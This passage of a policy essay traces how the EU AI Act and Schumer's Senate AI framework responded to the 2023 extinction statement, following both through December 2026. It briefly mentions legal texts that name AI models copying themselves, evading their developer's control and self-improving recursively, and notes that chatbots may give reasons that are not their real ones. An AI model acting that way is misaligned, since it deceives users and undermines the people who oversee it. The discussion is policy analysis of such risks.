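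But his own bill is an odd example of that distraction, since it dealt with surveillance, discrimination and most of the other harms on Bender's list. It isn't strong evidence against her either, because the committees had largely written it before the extinction statement came out. The negotiations that followed are a better test of how the statement affected lawmakers' priorities.

### What did OpenAI want?

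In May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon took this back, saying the company had no plans to leave. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents that Time obtained through freedom of information requests to show that OpenAI had by then been talking to EU officials about the law for almost a year.

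At a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI staff told Commission officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September the company sent the Commission and Council a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it argued, though it accepted that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Parliament's version contained neither that amendment nor earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Time that OpenAI had got what it asked for.

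They did, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI's lobbying caused it. Microsoft and Google had lobbied along the same lines. Svenja Hahn, who spoke for Parliament's liberal group in the debate, described the outcome as a deliberate choice of quality standards over bans or a high-risk label, to avoid overregulation. Parliament did put duties on the makers of foundation models, an approach OpenAI told Time it supported.

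OpenAI's position was a little less two-faced than it looks. Altman had asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models, and a person can want that without wanting heavy rules for GPT-3. But OpenAI's objection went beyond GPT-3. It did not want the law to cover "all our general purpose AI systems" by default, and it cited its own safety measures as a reason. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, told Time that this came down to "trust us to self-regulate". Altman toured the world's capitals to call for regulation, but a Commission source complained that at the June meeting OpenAI had not told officials what good regulation would look like.

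### What ended up in the law?

Of the two provisions Satariano led with, the one on disclosing training data survived more fully than the ban on live facial recognition. The final law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. It keeps the facial recognition ban, but with large exceptions. Police may use the technology in public places to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes, normally after a court or independent authority has approved it. Parliament had deleted three similar exceptions from the Commission's original proposal in June 2023. Satariano had warned that exemptions were still undecided.

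The biggest change for anyone worried about extinction was a new category for models posing "systemic risk". Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that the negotiators renamed foundation models "general purpose AI" models and put the most capable of them in this category. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold based on the technology itself rather than its intended use. Makers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Welcoming the December 2023 deal in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, Tudorache said the rules would ensure that large models "do not present systemic risks to the Union".

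Recital 110 of the final law gives examples of such risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves. The wording about control is almost identical to that in the declaration governments signed at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, a month before the EU deal. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had announced that summit about a week after the extinction statement. The warnings of that spring could therefore plausibly have influenced the EU's law, though too late for the vote that the Times covered. But the recital doesn't mention extinction, and the chain reaction it describes could affect "up to an entire city".

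The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, is more direct. Its safety chapter names loss of control as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the law apply either way.

### Where does the law stand in December 2026?

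Lawmakers have since delayed much of what Benifei cared about most. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for some systems. Most of these duties had been due to start in August 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were running late. During the June 2023 debate, Axel Voss, a German conservative, had called for these standards to be ready in time. Critics quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* saw the delay as a significant threat to the law and objected to a clause that lets companies deploy some systems early without meeting all the requirements.

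The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The law's original bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

The EU's rules for the most capable models, which cover loss of control, are in force, but its rules for AI that screens job applicants or grades students are not yet. This is nearly the reverse of what Benifei described in 2023. Late standards and pressure to cut red tape explain the delay better than any preoccupation with extinction, though the result looks a little like the distraction he and Bender feared.

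## What did Schumer propose on June 21, and what came of it?

A week after the European Parliament voted, Chuck Schumer presented a plan for AI legislation in the US Senate. He had no bill, and few of his colleagues were ready to write one. The Times had reported in March 2023 that lawmakers in Washington did not understand AI, and in June it described a man who had offered to teach them about it.

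The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, published on June 7, 2023, reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. At one dinner he showed ChatGPT to 60 members of the House and had it write a bill naming a post office after one of his hosts. Other technology executives had testified to Congress only after threats of subpoenas, but Altman asked for both meetings and regulation.

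When Altman testified to a Senate panel on May 16, he proposed an independent agency for AI, licences and safety standards. He also backed a proposal by the panel's chair, Richard Blumenthal, for risk labels like the nutrition labels on food. Blumenthal raised extinction by quoting an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied about jobs. When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he hardly spoke of AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

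The Times gave most of its June 7 story to people Altman had impressed and raised his conflict of interest only at the end. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out that licensing and testing could favour established companies like Altman's. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said. The story doesn't mention the extinction statement, released eight days earlier with Altman's signature. The worries it describes in Washington are about jobs, security and China.

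### Innovation first

Schumer's effort also began before the statement. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) listed four "guardrails" he had in mind. Companies would identify who trained an algorithm and for whom, disclose its data, explain how it arrived at its answers, and keep to strong ethical boundaries. On June 13, the day the European Parliament debated the AI Act, the Senate held its first AI briefing for all senators.

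Schumer gave his speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. His SAFE Innovation Framework was a list of five aims, according to the CSIS (2023) transcript. Security meant keeping AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries and criminals, and protecting workers whose jobs it might take. Accountability meant holding companies responsible if they track children, discriminate in hiring or use artists' work without paying. Foundations meant democracy, and he warned that fake campaign footage could discredit elections as early as 2024. Explainability meant that people should be able to find out why a system gave one answer rather than another.

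The fifth aim, innovation, was the "North Star". Schumer argued that innovation needed guardrails because if people thought AI was unsafe, their distrust would slow or stop its development. This makes sense for biased hiring software, which can lose customers once people distrust it, but it is a strange argument to apply to extinction. If AI might kill everyone, the public would be right to want to stop, and calming them would be a mistake. Schumer told those who wanted to turn back that he knew of no case in history when people had mastered an innovation and then turned back from it, but the United States did so when it renounced biological weapons in 1969.

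Schumer called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge. He wanted users to learn in simple terms where an answer came from, but he thought forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would expose valuable secrets and help America's adversaries. So he proposed requiring companies to build a system that explains answers without showing the inner workings.

Trade secrets were a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of explaining the systems' answers at all. If a chatbot recommended one medicine over another and the patient asked why, the company could publish every number in the model and the patient still wouldn't know. The company's engineers probably wouldn't either. Schumer acknowledged that even experts don't always know why these systems produce the answers they do. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but they may not be the real ones. Schumer was proposing to require something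 that nobody yet knew how to build, and he left the solution to "the ingenuity of the experts and companies".

### Doomsday as one subject of ten

Schumer never used the word "extinction". He came closest when he listed four dangers of AI, ending with "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He did not return to this risk of losing control, and when he spoke of survival, he meant the survival of democracy.

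Schumer proposed a series of AI Insight Forums, at which experts would sit down with senators and do "years of work in a matter of months". The prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, lists ten subjects, although he told the audience there were nine. They include copyright, the workforce, national security and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". Nothing in the April guardrails resembled that last one, and the timing fits, so the warnings in May may well have put it on the list, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

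Some reporters connected Schumer's plan to the extinction statement for him. Pecorin (2023) opened the ABC News report *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* with the statement and continued, "Now, Congress is wading into the regulatory space". Jalonick (2023) began the Associated Press report with Schumer's call for the government to regulate AI companies quickly. Both openings make the plan sound firmer than it was. Schumer proposed no specific rules, and as Axios (2023) pointed out, committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation after the forums.

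Asked how long this would take, Schumer said "months would be the proper timeline". He was not impressed by other countries' efforts and said most of them had been "quite quick". Those efforts included the AI Act, which had been proposed 26 months earlier and was still not law.

### Did the country need new laws?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Schumer's plan could bring a great deal of regulation. Its paper *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* argued that existing laws, agencies and courts already govern much of what AI does. This is partly right, since an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software made the choice. A later critique published by the New York State Senate responded to a related argument, complaining that there was "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", only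 executive orders that come and go.

Both can be true, because general laws that don't mention AI still cover many of the harms it does. But R Street's argument is weakest for the dangers in the extinction statement. Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if AI caused human extinction.

By contrast, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that Schumer's effort put too much emphasis on audits. She told a reporter, in an article the institute republished, that audits would leave under-resourced outsiders to police some of the richest companies in the world, which she called "a fairly weak foundation". She also shared Emily Bender's worry about distraction.

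Schumer's speech mentions audits only in passing, so her complaint fits the talk around his office better than the speech. Audits can be effective, though. METR's investigators learned a good deal at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had agreed to let them in. An audit is worth much more if the company can't refuse it and a regulator can act on the result, and Schumer proposed neither.

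### Who was in the room?

The longest-lasting complaint was about industry's role in the process. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote to Schumer on June 15, 2023, before the speech, to ask for public hearings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they recall that he instead held nine forums closed to the public and the press. They write that technology executives got "extraordinary access" to senators, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record.

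Schumer had a reasonable case against ordinary hearings, where each senator gets five minutes for questions. Closed meetings also let politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment. He invited critics, including Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups. She took part, though she said industry groups had pushed hard for innovation over protection.

Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the guests at the first forum in September. The forum on doomsday scenarios met on December 6. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell attended, along with Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Malo Bourgon, who heads the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Bourgon argued that general AI systems would be unlike earlier technologies and that the old approach to regulation would not work for them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who thinks such fears are overblown,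 also attended and later wrote that regulators might stifle innovation and open-source work in the name of safety. Senators heard from people on both sides of the argument about catastrophe, but voters could not listen to the discussion.

### The roadmap

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published the result, a 31-page "roadmap" for the committees. Its firmest proposal was for Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, a figure reported in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024), which added that Schumer thought defence might get a similar amount. On regulation, the roadmap mostly asked committees to consider measures. According to The Washington Times (2024), these included a ban on AI for social scoring, which the European Parliament had already approved.

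A trade group whose members include Microsoft welcomed the focus on innovation. Others were scathing. Amba Kak of AI Now told The Hill that she had read "a lot of ‘send to committee to consider’". Spencer Overton, a law professor, told Tech Policy Press that the word "bias" appeared three times in the document. *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, from Digital Arizona News, reports that "space debris" appeared just as often. It also quotes the campaigner Evan Greer's complaint that industry seemed to have had outsize influence. Schumer's spokeswoman replied that he shared the critics' goals and would work with them as legislation was written, but this did not really address Greer's complaint about industry.

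Roll Call compared the roadmap with the extinction statement and remarked that the roadmap "made no mention of extinction risks". That is a little unfair, because the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction among the dangers its members had recognised. The group also asks committees to work out how likely AGI is and how much risk it would bring, but it proposes no rule to deal with that risk. Bengio's side got a sentence and a request for further study, and Wiley's side got little more. Spending got most of the attention, so this was not the distraction that Bender feared.

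### Where does US law stand in December 2026?

No legislation followed within months. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed forums contributed to the failures, because the public never learned why the bills mattered. They may be right, but Rumman Chowdhury, a State Department adviser who had briefed the senators, told Roll Call that specific legislation was unlikely in an election year when voters cared most about inflation.

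Democrats lost the Senate that November. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Congress has since passed narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against posting intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent, but it has not passed a general law on AI.

Trump signed his own AI order on June 2, 2026. In it, according to Semafor, he asked companies for 30 days' notice of powerful new models. Altman was back in Washington the next day to see Schumer and others, while OpenAI encouraged states to pass matching laws to fill the "federal vacuum".

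Several bills would go further. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill on the most advanced models, followed in July. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

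The states have more to lose from such clauses than they did in 2023. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| State | Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
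| New York | RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

California's law addresses the fears of 2023 more directly than anything Schumer proposed. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. Like the European law, it covers disasters far smaller than extinction.

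AI has since become an issue in the contest for Senate leadership. Democrats won back the Senate on November 3, 2026, and 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland then challenged Schumer for the leadership and made AI regulation a central part of his campaign. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The Senate moves like a glacier." He promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause.

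John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates on November 19. His letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) begins with jobs, energy bills and farmers' water. It also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. The ban would be meant to keep them from advancing "beyond our ability to control them", a danger Schumer had mentioned in half a sentence in 2023.

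Schumer beat Van Hollen and will be majority leader again when the new Senate meets in January. On December 6 he told the Times that he would not run for re-election in 2028, as PBS News' *Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer won't seek reelection in 2028* (2026) reported. He has two years left to pass the legislation he once expected to pass in months, and throughout he will need the signature of a president who opposes what he calls "robust regulation".
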